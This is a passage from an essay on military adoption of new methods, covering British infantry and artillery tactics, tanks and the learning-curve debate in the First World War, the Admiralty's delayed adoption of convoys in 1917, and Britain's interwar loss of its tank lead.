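The figures come from Lloyd George. His total for 1918 includes guns for aircraft and separate machine-gun units, so no battalion had 64 of its own. J.F.C. Fuller, a British officer and military theorist, wrote that the number of automatic weapons rose from 24 to over 500, apparently per division.

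In October 1915 the army also created the Machine Gun Corps and began moving the Vickers guns out of the battalions into companies that served whole brigades. The transfer took months. A battalion of the King's Royal Rifle Corps at Salonika, in Greece, kept its gun section until May 1916, according to Vickers MG's *Kings Royal Rifle Corps*. Some officers disliked losing their guns, but the new corps brought the specialists together, and they soon found more ambitious uses for the weapon.

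The most important development was the machine-gun barrage. Because bullets fall in a curve, gunners with accurate maps and some mathematics could fire over their own infantry and hit ground they could not see. Applin had tried this in South Africa in 1904. Raymond Brutinel, a French-born officer with the Canadians, developed it during the war, and Canadian troops used it at Vimy Ridge in April 1917. At Messines in June, Applin commanded 280 guns firing over the attacking infantry. Haig then had his senior commanders watch demonstrations, and it became a normal part of British attacks. It was especially valuable against counter-attacks, when the infantry could send up a flare to call for fire on ground the gunners had already measured. *Hamel*, in the *British Journal for Military History*, describes how Australian gunners controlled whole batteries by telephone and wireless by the Battle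 of Hamel in 1918.

The Lewis gun restored the firepower that the infantry had lost to the new corps. By 1916 Britain was issuing it down to the platoon, a unit of a few dozen men. Lewis gunners could pin down the defenders while riflemen and grenade throwers advanced, so a platoon could attack a strongpoint without waiting for help. This was close to what McMahon, who was killed in November 1914, had proposed before the war. The infantry's new methods were part of a wider improvement in British tactics.

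### Keeping level with the enemy

The Maxim gun was usable in defence by about 1890. It became usable in attack later, because the standard machine guns of 1914 weighed 30 to 60 kilograms, often without their mountings, according to *Weapons of War*. France and Germany faced an existential threat from each other throughout these years, while the danger to Britain was less direct. Britain fielded the gun within about five years of its invention but did not fully integrate it until 1916–17.

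Before the First World War, rivalry worked much as Waltz's theory predicts. Armies watched a foreign war, bought more machine guns after it and ended up with similar numbers. But copying limited what they bought. At the 1909 conference, Murray said that Britain had a proportionate number of machine guns compared with other powers, although it had not studied them enough. An army that measured itself against its rivals had little reason to pay for six guns a battalion when its rivals had two.

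Heavy casualties ended this complacency, and how quickly each army could act on what it had learned then depended on its factories. Germany had the best factories in 1914, and by 1918 it had 31.5 machine guns per kilometre of front on the Marne, up from 3.5 in 1914. But it did not field its own light machine gun until early 1917, because its war economy required a design based on the existing heavy gun. Until then, German infantry made do with captured Lewis guns.

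## How fast did the British Army learn to fight on the Western Front?

Machine guns inflicted heavy losses on attackers in 1915, but a well-prepared attack could still take the enemy's front trench. At Neuve Chapelle, on 10 March, British guns bombarded a short stretch of the German line for 35 minutes, and the infantry captured the village the same morning. Over the next two days they gained almost nothing more. At Loos in September they again took the front line on the first day and then stalled, with far heavier losses. Historians call capturing the front trench "breaking in". "Breaking through" meant getting past all the German trenches before the defenders could close the gap, and no British attack in 1915 did so.

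Attacks ran into trouble once the infantry left their own trenches. Shellfire cut the telephone wires, the radios of the time were too heavy to carry forward, and a runner might need hours to reach headquarters. As a result, generals did not know where to send reserves or aim the guns. The next German position was often out of range of the field artillery, which had to move up over ground its own shells had churned. Meanwhile, the Germans brought in fresh troops by rail and road.

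A longer bombardment destroyed more of the defences but showed the Germans where to send troops. According to The Long, Long Trail's *How the British artillery developed and became a war-winning factor in 1914-1918*, British gunners in 1915 and 1916 mostly aimed at trenches and barbed wire, believing that they had to destroy the enemy in his forward position. They fired for a week before the infantry attacked on 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme. The army suffered about 57,000 casualties that day, including more than 19,000 dead.

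The gunners also lacked suitable shells. Shrapnel, which sprays bullets from the air, killed men in the open but did little harm to men underground. The Western Front Association's *The Control Of British Artillery Fire On The Western Front* dates the first tests of high-explosive shells in the standard field gun to October 1914, and notes that supply met the army's full needs only from 1916.

### The creeping barrage

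Until 1916 British guns usually fired at the German front trench until the infantry attacked, then switched to a target further back. This gave the defenders time to climb out of their dugouts and man their machine guns before the attackers arrived. In a creeping barrage, the gunners laid a line of bursting shells just ahead of their own infantry and moved it forward on a timetable, often by 100 yards every few minutes. The shells only had to keep the Germans under cover until the infantry reached them.

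Sources disagree about when the British first tried the creeping barrage. The National Army Museum's *First creeping barrage* gives August 1916, while Weapons and Warfare describes experiments at Loos in September 1915 and wider use on the Somme. They probably differ over how closely a barrage had to follow a steady timetable to count as creeping. Bulgarian gunners had already used the method at the siege of Adrianople in March 1913, according to the encyclopedia entry *Creeping Barrage*. By late 1916 the creeping barrage was the standard British method of supporting an attack.

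The creeping barrage still depended on good ammunition, accurate guns and firm ground. NZHistory's *The creeping barrage* credits it with much of the success at Messines in June 1917, but on 12 October, at Bellevue Spur near Passchendaele, the barrage was ragged and some shells fell on the New Zealanders it was meant to protect. The guns stood in mud and shifted as they fired. Even after the army had used the method for a year, it could fail badly in wet weather.

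### Locating guns and predicted fire

A barrage could suppress machine guns, but German artillery could still shell the attackers from miles behind the line. The British therefore needed to find guns they could not see. In flash spotting, observers at several surveyed posts each measured the direction to the same muzzle flash, and the gun lay where their lines crossed.

Sound ranging used differences in the time at which a gun's report reached several microphones. If it reached microphone A later than microphone B, the gun was nearer to B, and the difference between its two distances equalled the speed of sound multiplied by the delay:

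distance to A − distance to B = speed of sound × (time at A − time at B)

The points that satisfy this equation lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third microphone supplied another curve, and the gun lay where the curves met. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a timing error of a hundredth of a second caused an error of about three and a half metres in the difference in distance. The error in the gun's position could be much larger because the curves often crossed at a narrow angle. The calculation also had to be corrected for wind and temperature.

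The physicist Lawrence Bragg set up the first British sound-ranging station in Flanders in the autumn of 1915. His early microphones responded better to voices and the crack of passing shells than to the deep boom of a distant gun. In 1916 Corporal William Tucker devised a microphone with a hot wire, which cooled and changed its electrical resistance when low-pitched sound moved air across it. The army spread the equipment along the front that year, and by the attack on Vimy Ridge in April 1917 the British and Canadians could locate most of the opposing guns. Before the Battle of Amiens in August 1918 they located 504 of the 530 opposing guns, according to Weapons and Warfare.

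Even when British gunners knew where a German gun stood, they could not be sure of hitting it without first giving warning. They normally "registered" a target by firing trial shots while an observer reported where they landed, and a few days of trial shots from newly arrived batteries revealed that an attack was coming. Predicted fire replaced the trial shots with calculation. Surveyors fixed each gun's position on an accurate map, and gunners corrected for wind, air temperature, the type of shell and the wear of the barrel. Ignoring air resistance, range varies with the square of a shell's speed, so a barrel worn enough to slow a shell by one per cent would drop it about 200 metres short at ten kilometres. Air resistance reduces the error, but it would still be large enough to miss a gun pit.

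At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, about 1,000 British guns opened fire together without taking ranging shots first, so the Germans had little warning. The British needed maps, weather reports, tests of their gun barrels and the locations of their targets to do this on such a scale, which helps to explain why it came three years after trench warfare began. They made it routine in the summer of 1918.

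### The new platoon

In February 1917 British headquarters in France issued a pamphlet, SS 143, that reorganised the infantry platoon. Until then, the platoon's four sections had mostly contained riflemen, and commanders often grouped specialists with grenades or light machine guns elsewhere in the battalion. Under SS 143, one section had rifles, one had a Lewis light machine gun, one had hand grenades and one had grenades fired from rifles. Every platoon could now attack a strongpoint in the way the Lewis gun had made possible.

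The army had issued most of these weapons before the pamphlet appeared. Grenades became common in 1915 and the Lewis gun reached platoons in 1916, but integrating them took up to another year. The Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers* argues that the army failed to see the Lewis gun's value in attack when combined with other weapons, and suggests that hopes for the tank contributed to this failure. The criticism fits 1915 and 1916 better than the period after SS 143, when the gun had its own section.

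Issuing a pamphlet was also much easier than retraining a million infantrymen. Divisions began running their own schools in late 1915 and early 1916, with little coordination between them, and headquarters did not set out common courses until the summer of 1917, in another pamphlet, SS 152. The best divisions were using the new methods by April 1917, while others were still learning them a year later.

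### The tank

The tank could crush barbed wire and carry machine guns or light cannon across a trench. In *Lions Led by Donkeys* (Defence-in-Depth, 2014), the historian Robert Foley traces its origins to officers on the edge of the fighting and to Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty until May 1915. They used their social connections to bypass the army's normal channels.

A prototype tank passed its trials early in 1916, and tanks went into action on the Somme on 15 September. According to the historian J.P. Harris, cited in *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training* (Ventham, 2016), of 50 tanks sent to France with ten in reserve, 48 were fit for action, 36 reached the assembly point, 30 started and 21 fought. The crews had trained on too few vehicles under instructors who knew only a little more than they did.

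Harris argues that Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, was so enthusiastic about the tank that he used it too soon and in too small a number, although critics have long accused him of neglecting it. Haig did give up the chance of a larger surprise. But commanders had no other way to learn how tanks would behave in battle, and waiting for several hundred would have meant training their crews on guesswork. Revealing the secret also did little harm, because Germany built only about twenty tanks of its own design.

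At Cambrai the army used more than 370 fighting tanks on ground that was still firm. The tanks cut the wire and the guns fired without ranging shots beforehand, so the British did not need the usual long bombardment. The infantry advanced about four miles in places on the first day. But 179 tanks were out of action by evening, more than half of them because they had broken down or got stuck. The Germans took back much of the ground in a counter-attack ten days later.

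Breakdowns also limited what tanks could do at Amiens. More than 400 went into action on 8 August 1918, and the attackers advanced up to eight miles. About 145 were fit to fight the next day, and only six on 12 August. This supports Ventham's view that the tanks' uneven record in the last months of the war was due more to their small numbers and mechanical weakness than to poor doctrine or training. Tim Travers argued that tanks could have won the war earlier in 1918 if headquarters had been more receptive to them and had enough of them. More tanks would have helped, but at the rate they broke down at Amiens, hundreds more would have added only a few days of fighting.

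The table gives approximate dates. "Effective use" means the first major attack in which the method worked on a large scale.

| Method | First British trial | General issue or use | Effective use | Lag from trial to effective use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping barrage | September 1915, in a crude form | Late 1916 | April 1917 | 19 months |
| Sound ranging and flash spotting | 1915 | Second half of 1916 | April 1917 | About 18 months |
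| Predicted fire on a large scale | November 1917 | Summer 1918 | November 1917 | None, but nine months to routine use |
| Platoon with specialist sections | 1916 | February 1917 | April 1917 | Up to a year |
| Tank | September 1916, in battle | Summer 1917 | November 1917, for one day; August 1918, as part of a sustained advance | 14 to 23 months |

### The learning curve and its critics

Historians coined the phrase "learning curve" for this improvement. Philpott's *Beyond the 'Learning Curve'* reports a suggestion that the phrase began in the 1980s among historians at the Sandhurst military academy, including Paddy Griffith and Gary Sheffield. They were answering the popular belief that stupid generals had sent brave soldiers to die. Griffith's *Battle Tactics of the Western Front* (1994) put the turning point at the Somme, which he thought had turned an inexperienced mass army into a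 largely experienced one. Sheffield's *Forgotten Victory* (2001) presents the Hundred Days, the offensive of August to November 1918, as a great British military achievement.

Travers accepted that the army's tactics became more flexible, but thought its senior officers never fully understood the new kind of war. He attributed the outcome in 1918 more to German failure than to British success. Philpott agrees with Travers that headquarters kept imagining battle as a fixed series of stages, ending in a decisive attack and a pursuit, long after this had stopped matching what happened at the front. He also thinks the idea of a learning curve makes change look steadier and more distinctively British than it was. French generals were working on the same problems, and on 1 July 1916 the French Sixth Army, with enough guns under proper control, did much better than most of the British line.

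*Putting Knowledge in Power* (2015), a doctoral thesis by Aimée Fox-Godden, who later published as Aimée Fox, examines how new methods spread between army units in six theatres of war, including Gallipoli and Palestine. She concluded that the army used formal and informal ways of sharing them about equally. Headquarters printed pamphlets and ran schools. Commanders also attached new units to experienced ones, and officers asked old friends in other divisions what had worked. Engineers digging under the German lines recorded their experiences in *Mining Notes*, which let tunnelling companies learn from each other. Before the 3rd Australian Division went to France in 1916, its commander, John Monash, had it dig a trench system on Salisbury Plain where brigades could live for days and practise relieving each other.

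This freedom had drawbacks. Headquarters often left commanders to decide how far to follow its advice, and useful knowledge could disappear when the officer who held it died or moved on. Fox-Godden concedes that doctrine was written haphazardly until mid-1918. Cambridge University Press' *The British Army and the First World War* (2018), which introduces the book that followed, describes a "messy process" that included failure as well as success. That description fits the dates in the table better than a curve does.

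Foley (2014), in *Dumb donkeys or cunning foxes*, compared the British and German armies and attributed the differences in how they learned to their cultures. The larger German army, which had a strong general staff, spread new tactics quickly through schools and standard reports on recent fighting. In *Organizational Culture and Learning during the First World War* (Defence-in-Depth, 2015), he writes that tactical knowledge in the British army stayed local until near the end of the war, but that British officers' closer ties with civilians helped unusual ideas find a patron. He thinks this is why Britain invented the tank and Germany did not.

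Foley's comparison is convincing on training but weaker on the tank. France developed tanks independently, used them in April 1917 and built more than Britain did by the end of the war, so developing them did not require British-style informal networking. Germany was also mostly on the defensive in the west until 1918 and short of steel, which gave it less reason to build a machine for crossing trenches. Fox-Godden also disputes Foley's description of German learning as "horizontal", or passed directly between units. One group of German armies required its divisions to write the reports, and the high command distributed them, so much of the system was run from the top.

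The British also became more systematic than Foley's contrast suggests. A researcher on the 55th Division, replying to him on Defence-in-Depth, described how its commander, General Hugh Jeudwine, collected a report from the senior surviving soldier of every platoon, sometimes a private, after an attack in the summer of 1917. Foley answered that such systems still depended on individual commanders, and that he counted 1917 as late in the war. They therefore disagreed largely about whether two and a half years was a long time.

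The best evidence on how well the army fought by the end of the war comes from Jonathan Boff's *Winning and Losing on the Western Front* (2012), which compares the British Third Army with the two German armies opposite it during the Hundred Days. According to a review by Ramsey (2014), Boff found that the British combined infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft better than the Germans and could launch attacks in quicker succession. But some units could not or would not use the new methods, the skilled units did not all use the same method, and some generals kept tight control while others trusted their subordinates. These findings undermine the idea that the whole army moved along a learning curve together, though they support Sheffield's belief that it had become much better than its enemy.

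### Measuring improvement

Casualties are a poor measure of how much the British Army learned. By a common estimate, it lost about 3,600 men a day in the Hundred Days, compared with about 2,900 a day on the Somme. But in the Hundred Days it was attacking more often and over open ground, and it captured nearly 190,000 prisoners between July and November 1918.

Ground gained is also a misleading measure of learning, because it depends on the strength of the defence. The Third Army advanced more than sixty miles in the Hundred Days of 1918, but the Germans had advanced about forty that spring and were losing the war by the summer. On 21 March, the first day of the German offensive, the British suffered about 38,000 casualties, including some 21,000 prisoners. They had recently adopted a defence in depth, copied from the Germans, but many units had not built the positions or learned to use them.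 The British Army had become good at attacking while it was still bad at defending, so a single learning curve cannot describe its progress.

The Germans had suffered roughly a million casualties in that spring offensive by July, many of them among their best troops. Boff found that they began the Hundred Days short of men and then lost men faster than they could replace them. He also found that they made serious mistakes, such as controlling too much from the rear and fearing tanks and aircraft more than was warranted. American troops were arriving in large numbers, so the Germans could not expect the balance to improve.

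Allied industry made many of the new methods possible. A creeping barrage required millions of reliable shells, and gunners could not shell enemy batteries and protect the infantry at the same time until they had enough guns. Philpott thinks that on 1 July 1916 the army lacked resources and practice more than it lacked the right ideas. Its material advantage shrank as it advanced in 1918, because bad weather and long supply lines kept shells from reaching the guns. Boff found that the Third Army kept winning anyway, which is hard to explain by industrial output alone.

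A fairer test is to compare attacks on strong defences. The 46th Division, originally made up of part-time soldiers from the English Midlands, failed with heavy losses at Gommecourt on 1 July 1916. On 29 September 1918 it crossed the St Quentin Canal, part of the fortified Hindenburg Line, took about 4,200 prisoners and suffered fewer than 1,000 casualties. Fog and captured German plans helped it, and British guns along the whole front fired more than 900,000 shells in 24 hours. The defenders were also weaker than in 1916. Even so, the division had to follow a barrage closely, cross a deep canal and keep its attack organised on the far side, which few British divisions could have done two years earlier.

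### Adoption during a war

Sound ranging and the creeping barrage became usable in 1916, when the army had suitable microphones and enough shells. The tank became usable in quantity in 1917 but remained unreliable. The army fielded each within months of it becoming usable, then took about another year, sometimes longer, to integrate it into its operations. From the first trenches in the autumn of 1914, the army needed about two and a half years to learn to break into German defences reliably, and nearly four to learn to keep advancing afterwards.

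Shortages of guns and shells caused much of the delay in 1915. Later the main difficulty was teaching new methods to an army that had grown from about six divisions in France to about sixty, and that kept losing the men it had trained. Prejudice played a smaller part than either. British officers changed their minds without losing a war, but only after experiencing combat.

Rivalry also made the armies copy one another. British platoon tactics drew on French practice, and the Germans may have taken the creeping barrage from the Allies. This strongly supports the claim that military pressure speeds adoption, although methods still took one to two years to work on a large scale. German submarines were a more immediate existential threat to Britain than the fighting on the Western Front.

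## Why did the Admiralty refuse convoys until April 1917?

European navies had escorted merchant ships in convoys for centuries. *Naval Operations, Volume 5* (Newbolt, 1931), part of the British official history, quotes a bishop asking for escorted ships to Calais in 1513. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, therefore had no new machine to develop in 1917, but it had to change how merchant ships sailed and what its own warships did. The case is still a test of whether an existential threat makes an organisation change, because the navy knew the method well and Britain was in danger of running out of food.

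### The danger in numbers

On 1 February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships of every nationality around Britain without warning. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who headed the Royal Navy as First Sea Lord, gave the tonnage lost to submarines in *The Crisis of the Naval War*, his post-war defence of his record.

| Period | British | Allied | Neutral | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, September–December 1916 | 121,500 | 59,500 | 87,500 | 268,500 |
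| January 1917 | 104,000 | 62,000 | 116,000 | 282,000 |
| February 1917 | 256,000 | 77,000 | 131,000 | 464,000 |
| March 1917 | 283,000 | 74,000 | 149,000 | 506,000 |
| April 1917 | 513,000 | 133,000 | 185,000 | 831,000 |

Breemer (2022), in *Before Convoys*, gives 860,334 tons for April. This is higher than Jellicoe's figure, probably because Jellicoe left out fishing boats and ships lost to other causes. Breemer also counts 1,104 ships sunk from February to April, while nine submarines were lost. One in four steamers that left Britain that spring did not return.

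The American admiral William Sims reached London on 10 April, four days after the United States entered the war. He had believed newspaper reports that the British had the submarines under control. When Jellicoe showed him the real losses, Sims remarked that Germany seemed to be winning, and Jellicoe agreed. According to *Submarine Campaign*, a 1919 newspaper report, Sims later recalled Jellicoe telling him that Germany would win unless the losses stopped soon. In a cable of 14 April, Sims called the submarine campaign "the real crisis of the war" (*Rear Admiral William S. Sims to Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels*, 1917).

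### What the admirals objected to

In a January 1917 pamphlet, the Admiralty advised merchant ships to sail singly wherever submarines might attack, on the grounds that a larger group gave a submarine a better chance of hitting something and was harder to escort. Jellicoe had told ministers much the same in November 1916, when he commanded the Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet. David Lloyd George, who became Prime Minister that December, had suggested sending a dozen merchant ships with three warships, and Jellicoe replied that the merchant ships would never keep close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them.

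Ships in convoy had to hold their positions close together, without lights at night, and turn together on a signal. In February 1917 the naval staff asked the masters of cargo steamers in the London docks whether they could do this in groups of 12 to 20. The masters unanimously said no, and that they could manage two ships, or possibly three, at most. Many of their best officers had joined the navy, their coal was poor, and their engine rooms could not make small changes of speed. The masters were the right people to ask, but they greatly underestimated what they and their crews could do, as Jellicoe later acknowledged.

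Convoys would also waste shipping when Britain was already short of it. Every ship had to sail at the speed of the slowest, and a port might receive twenty cargoes at once after days of receiving none. Admiral Alexander Duff, who ran the Admiralty's new Anti-Submarine Division, added that ships in formation would lose the safety of zigzagging and straggle at night. Until April, the neutral United States might also have refused to let Britain assemble convoys in its harbours, but this legal difficulty did not affect Gibraltar or Canada.

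Sir Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the War Cabinet, answered most of these objections in a paper that Lloyd George put to Jellicoe and Duff on 13 February. He wrote that detours and port closures were already delaying ships, and that the army had taught harder skills than station-keeping to less promising men. He suggested grouping ships by speed and leaving the fastest out of convoys. He added that the navy always sailed its own battle fleet and its troopships under escort.

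Jellicoe replied to the point about troopships that they had crossed the submarine zone one at a time, each with its own escort. But the Admiralty had some evidence in favour of convoy before the crisis began. Since July 1916 the navy had escorted groups of merchant ships between Holland and Harwich, on the English east coast, and by the end of January 1917 it had lost only one straggler.

### The counting error

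The most serious objection to convoys was the shortage of escorts, which depended on how many ships needed protection. The Admiralty published a weekly figure of about 2,500 arrivals and as many departures. To discourage the enemy, it counted every call by every coaster and short-sea trader of 300 tons or more, so a coaster that stopped at four ports in a week was counted four times.

Commander Reginald Henderson of the Anti-Submarine Division and the Ministry of Shipping found that the real number of ocean-going ships was between 120 and 140 a week in each direction.

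- On the published figures, 2,500 ÷ 7 ≈ 357 ships a day each way.
- On Henderson's figures, 120 to 140 ÷ 7 ≈ 17 to 20 ships a day each way.

Many officers also thought a convoy needed nearly as many escorts as merchant ships. By that rule, the published figures would have required some 2,500 escort passages a week for arriving ships alone. Jellicoe's book describes an ideal convoy with six destroyers. If the 130 or so ocean-going ships arriving each week had sailed in groups of twenty, with six destroyers per group, they would have needed about 39 destroyer passages. With the corrected count, escorting them was therefore difficult but no longer impossible.

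Jellicoe's own figures suggest that the mistaken count of 2,500 arrivals a week does not explain the whole delay. He wrote that in February the staff put the need at 81 destroyers or sloops (small escort ships) for the homeward Atlantic trade and another 44 for the outward trade. The staff could not have reached so low a figure if they had planned escorts for 2,500 arrivals a week, so either some of them already had a better count or Jellicoe misdated the estimate. He had forty such ships available at the end of February, so he would have been short even with correct statistics.

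According to Newbolt, after officers revised the figures in April, they still needed seventy or more destroyers and could find between twenty and thirty immediately. About 279 were in home waters, but Jellicoe would not take away the destroyers that guarded the Grand Fleet against torpedo attack. He expected the German fleet to bring at least 88 destroyers to a battle. Many other small warships were patrolling shipping lanes or hunting submarines, but they rarely sank any. Hankey wanted to move them to convoys. Jellicoe feared that this would leave every ship outside a convoy unprotected, although Hankey thought the patrols gave little more than nominal protection on the ocean routes.

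### Why twenty ships are as hard to find as one

The January pamphlet was right that a convoy of twenty ships made a better target for a submarine captain than a single steamer, but it did not account for how much less often he would find a convoy than a ship sailing alone.

Suppose a submarine waits at a random point across an approach 200 miles wide, and its lookout can see a steamer's smoke ten miles away. He sights any ship that passes within ten miles on either side, which is a strip of sea 20 miles wide. A convoy of twenty ships in five columns might be two miles across, so it widens the strip only to 22 miles. These distances are illustrative, but the result depends little on them:

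- twenty ships sailing separately: 20 × (20 ÷ 200) = 2 sightings on average
- twenty ships in one convoy: 22 ÷ 200 = 0.11 sightings on average

The submarine sights ships about eighteen times as often when they sail separately. If it sinks half the lone ships it sees, it sinks one of the twenty on average. To do the same damage to convoys, it would have to sink nine ships each time it met a convoy, while destroyers attacked it. Most submarines would meet nothing and return to port with unused torpedoes.

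The calculation assumes that a submarine has to search for ships. Near the coast, it can wait off a headland or harbour mouth that every ship must pass, so grouping ships gives less protection there. Ships leaving a convoy for their separate ports were also exposed, as the Admiralty had feared. When convoys covered the ocean routes, German submarines moved toward coastal waters.

This arithmetic also weakens Jellicoe's argument for waiting until he could protect most of the trade. Much of a convoy's safety comes from not being found, which requires no destroyers. Newbolt thought the navy could have escorted incoming ships on one or possibly two North Atlantic routes in January. Even a few escorts there would probably have saved ships, and would have shown two months earlier that merchant crews could keep station.

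### The last week of April

A request from the French authorities led to a trial of convoys that the Admiralty had not sought. Submarines had been attacking the ships that carried British coal across the Channel, and on 7 February the navy began sending them over in groups, escorted mostly by armed trawlers. It called the groups "controlled sailings". By the end of March the Admiralty had six weeks of results, and losses had fallen sharply. On 3 April a conference of officers at Longhope, in Orkney, recommended convoys for the Scandinavian trade as well, and Jellicoe approved a trial.

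At the War Cabinet on 23 April, Lloyd George raised convoy again and cited Sims in support. Jellicoe answered that the Admiralty was still considering it, that destroyers were short, and that submarines had already torpedoed two ships in separate Scandinavian convoys. Two days later the War Cabinet decided that the Prime Minister should visit the Admiralty and investigate its whole anti-submarine campaign.

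On 26 April Duff sent Jellicoe a proposal for a general system of convoys, with estimates of the trade and the escorts. He cited the sudden rise in losses, the safety of the coal ships and the American entry into the war. Jellicoe approved it on 27 April. In a memorandum the same day, he warned his political chief that Britain would starve unless the government withdrew its army from Salonika and stopped all inessential imports. The memorandum did not mention convoys, so he evidently did not expect them to save the country by themselves.

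When Lloyd George arrived on 30 April, Duff told him that he had changed his mind. According to the Prime Minister's minute of the meeting, Duff reckoned that the navy could lose three ships from every convoy and be no worse off. That is roughly right if he was thinking of convoys of twenty ships. Losing three would be 15 per cent per crossing, and a steamer with one chance in four of being lost on a round trip faced a risk of about 13 per cent each way. Duff had earlier warned Lloyd George that trying convoys might end in a great disaster. He still disliked them in April, but by then shipping losses without them were disastrous.

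### Did Lloyd George force the change?

Duff had come to support convoys four days before Lloyd George learned of it, and Lloyd George wrote in a minute that he was gratified by the news. This rules out one version of the episode, in which the Prime Minister went to the Admiralty, heard a junior officer contradict the admirals, and ordered convoys on the spot. *Wartime Policy, Admirals at Variance*, a press report of 1931, traces one telling of that version to the retired Admiral Sir Reginald Custance and records Jellicoe's denial. People often cite the episode to show that civilians have to force armed forces to change.

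Lloyd George's memoirs argue more convincingly that the prospect of his visit frightened the admirals into acting first. Weapons and Warfare also describes the visit as a threat and adds that dissenting officers were supplying the War Cabinet with facts. Breemer gives much of the credit to two such officers, Henderson and Captain Kenneth Dewar of the Operations Division, though their accounts are so alike that he cannot tell who began the inquiry. Duff's proposal came a day after the War Cabinet's decision, which supports the idea of a threat.

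Arthur Marder, the American naval historian, concluded that Lloyd George had not imposed convoy on the Admiralty, though his coming visit may have hastened the decision. Nicholas Black, who wrote a later study of the naval staff, thinks the staff reached the decision largely through its own work. They have the better case. Duff's paper contained detailed estimates that his officers could hardly have begun only the day before, Henderson's inquiry with the Ministry of Shipping had been going on for some time, and the coal trials had begun eleven weeks earlier. Lloyd George had kept asking about convoy since November, which made it harder for the Admiralty to drop the subject, but without his visit the decision would probably still have come within days or weeks.

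Newbolt's official account treats Jellicoe kindly and should be read with some caution. The National Maritime Museum's archive record for *Typescript of chapter on convoy systems* describes an earlier version of his chapter that was cancelled after Jellicoe and others objected. The documents Newbolt printed are therefore safer evidence than his praise of Jellicoe.

### Losses in convoy and outside it

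From March to August 1917, 8,825 ships crossed the Channel in the coal convoys and 14 were lost, or about one in 630. Jellicoe thought the ships' small size and shallow draught had helped. On the more exposed Scandinavian route, about 70 of some 6,000 were lost between April and December, or one in 86. German surface ships sank fifteen of those in two raids, in October and December, overwhelming destroyers that were there to counter submarines. In April, two admirals had predicted such raids.

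The historian Paul Fontenoy counts 154 losses among the 16,539 ships convoyed across the Atlantic between May 1917 and the end of the war, just under one per cent. The 154 losses include 36 stragglers and 16 ships lost to ordinary dangers of the sea. By a common estimate, ships in convoy were lost at about a tenth the rate of ships sailing alone.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of convoy. In a telegram of 11 August 1917, the British Admiralty (1917) limited the North Atlantic convoys to ships that could cover at least 200 miles a day, or a little over eight knots, and excluded those faster than twelve knots. The slowest ships, which were the easiest to catch, still sailed alone, and they were more exposed than before because the convoys had taken most of the available escorts. But total losses also fell, and in 1918 submarines rarely sank more than 300,000 tons a month, so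 they had not simply switched to ships outside the convoys.

The navy could not convoy all trade at once. An experimental convoy from Gibraltar arrived in the second half of May, and the first from the United States in June. To run a transatlantic convoy every four days in each direction, the British Admiralty (1917) wanted 14 escort vessels for the ocean passage and 18 destroyers, and hoped to use American destroyers based in Ireland. According to a note to another British Admiralty cable, the United States Navy was at first unwilling to let its destroyers escort convoys. According to Jellicoe's book, about 40 per cent of homeward Atlantic trade sailed in convoy at first, then 60, 80 and finally all of it. Convoys from the South Atlantic and outward-bound convoys began in August. Most coastal shipping had no convoys until the middle of 1918.

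### Twelve weeks under siege

Convoys were usable against submarines by July 1916 at the latest, when the Dutch sailings began. The threat became existential in February 1917, and twelve weeks later the Admiralty decided to adopt convoys. During those twelve weeks submarines sank about 1.8 million tons of shipping, some of which earlier convoys would have saved. The navy introduced convoys on the main Atlantic routes in the four months after the decision and took about a year to integrate them with coastal shipping. This was faster than the army's progress with the tank, but the navy already had the ships.

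A real shortage of destroyers, misleading statistics, a belief in patrols that the results did not support, and a failure to work out how rarely a submarine would meet a convoy all contributed to the delay. Attachment to old ways explains little, since convoy was itself an old practice. The case gives limited support to the strong form of the claim about rivalry. Danger made the admirals accept an experiment they still distrusted before they had lost the war, but only once losses were so high that failure would do almost no further harm.

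The Admiralty also failed to learn from the German navy. British submarines had been attacking merchant ships carrying Swedish trade across the Baltic, and from April 1916 the Germans regularly escorted these ships. Shipping losses then fell sharply.

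## Why did Britain lose its lead in tanks between the wars?

Britain invented the tank and ended the First World War with more than twenty tank battalions, but within a few years it had four. Even so, it led the world in mechanised warfare until the early 1930s, according to the publisher's description of J.P. Harris's *Men, ideas, and tanks*. Harris's chapter on 1931 to 1936 is titled "Losing the lead". By that dating, Britain fell behind after its experiments had succeeded, and part of the decline came after its government had recognised Germany as a likely enemy.

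### Ten years without a great war

The War Cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule on 15 August 1919 and told the services that they would need no expeditionary force for a great war. Megargee (2000) argues in *The Army Before Last* that this was purely a budget decision. The foreign minister did not attend the meeting, and ministers ignored an Admiralty study that recommended planning on five years. They limited defence spending to £120 million a year, of which the army and the air force would share £75 million.

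The Cabinet meant the rule to last for one year, but nobody formally reviewed it until 1924. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, prompted the 1928 decision to renew it automatically. After Japan attacked Manchuria in 1931, the chiefs of staff protested that they could no longer carry out their duties. The Cabinet dropped the rule on 23 March 1932, but warned that the Depression would prevent any large rise in spending.

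Churchill wanted the rule to hold back mass production without hampering new ideas, but it left arms factories with little work for a decade. In 1935 a committee of officials and service chiefs concluded that the services could hardly be ready for war before 1942, even with an immediate loan of £200 million, because industry could not produce the equipment any faster.

*Interwar*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the British and Commonwealth armies, gives the spending of each service, shown below in millions of pounds.

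| Financial year | Army | Navy | Air force | Army's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924/5 | 44.8 | 55.6 | 14.3 | 39% |
| 1928/9 | 40.5 | 56.9 | 16.1 | 36% |
| 1932/3 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 17.1 | 35% |
| 1935/6 | 44.6 | 64.8 | 27.5 | 33% |
| 1937/8 | 77.9 | 102.0 | 82.3 | 30% |
| 1938/9 | 121.4 | 127.3 | 133.8 | 32% |
| 1939/40 | 242.4 | 181.8 | 294.8 | 34% |

Prices were stable or falling in the 1920s, so the army lost less than these sums suggest. According to *Interwar*, Britain kept defence spending at 2.7 to 2.9 per cent of national output even through the Depression. The army's difficulty was that it came after the navy for funding throughout the 1920s, and after the air force as well by 1937.

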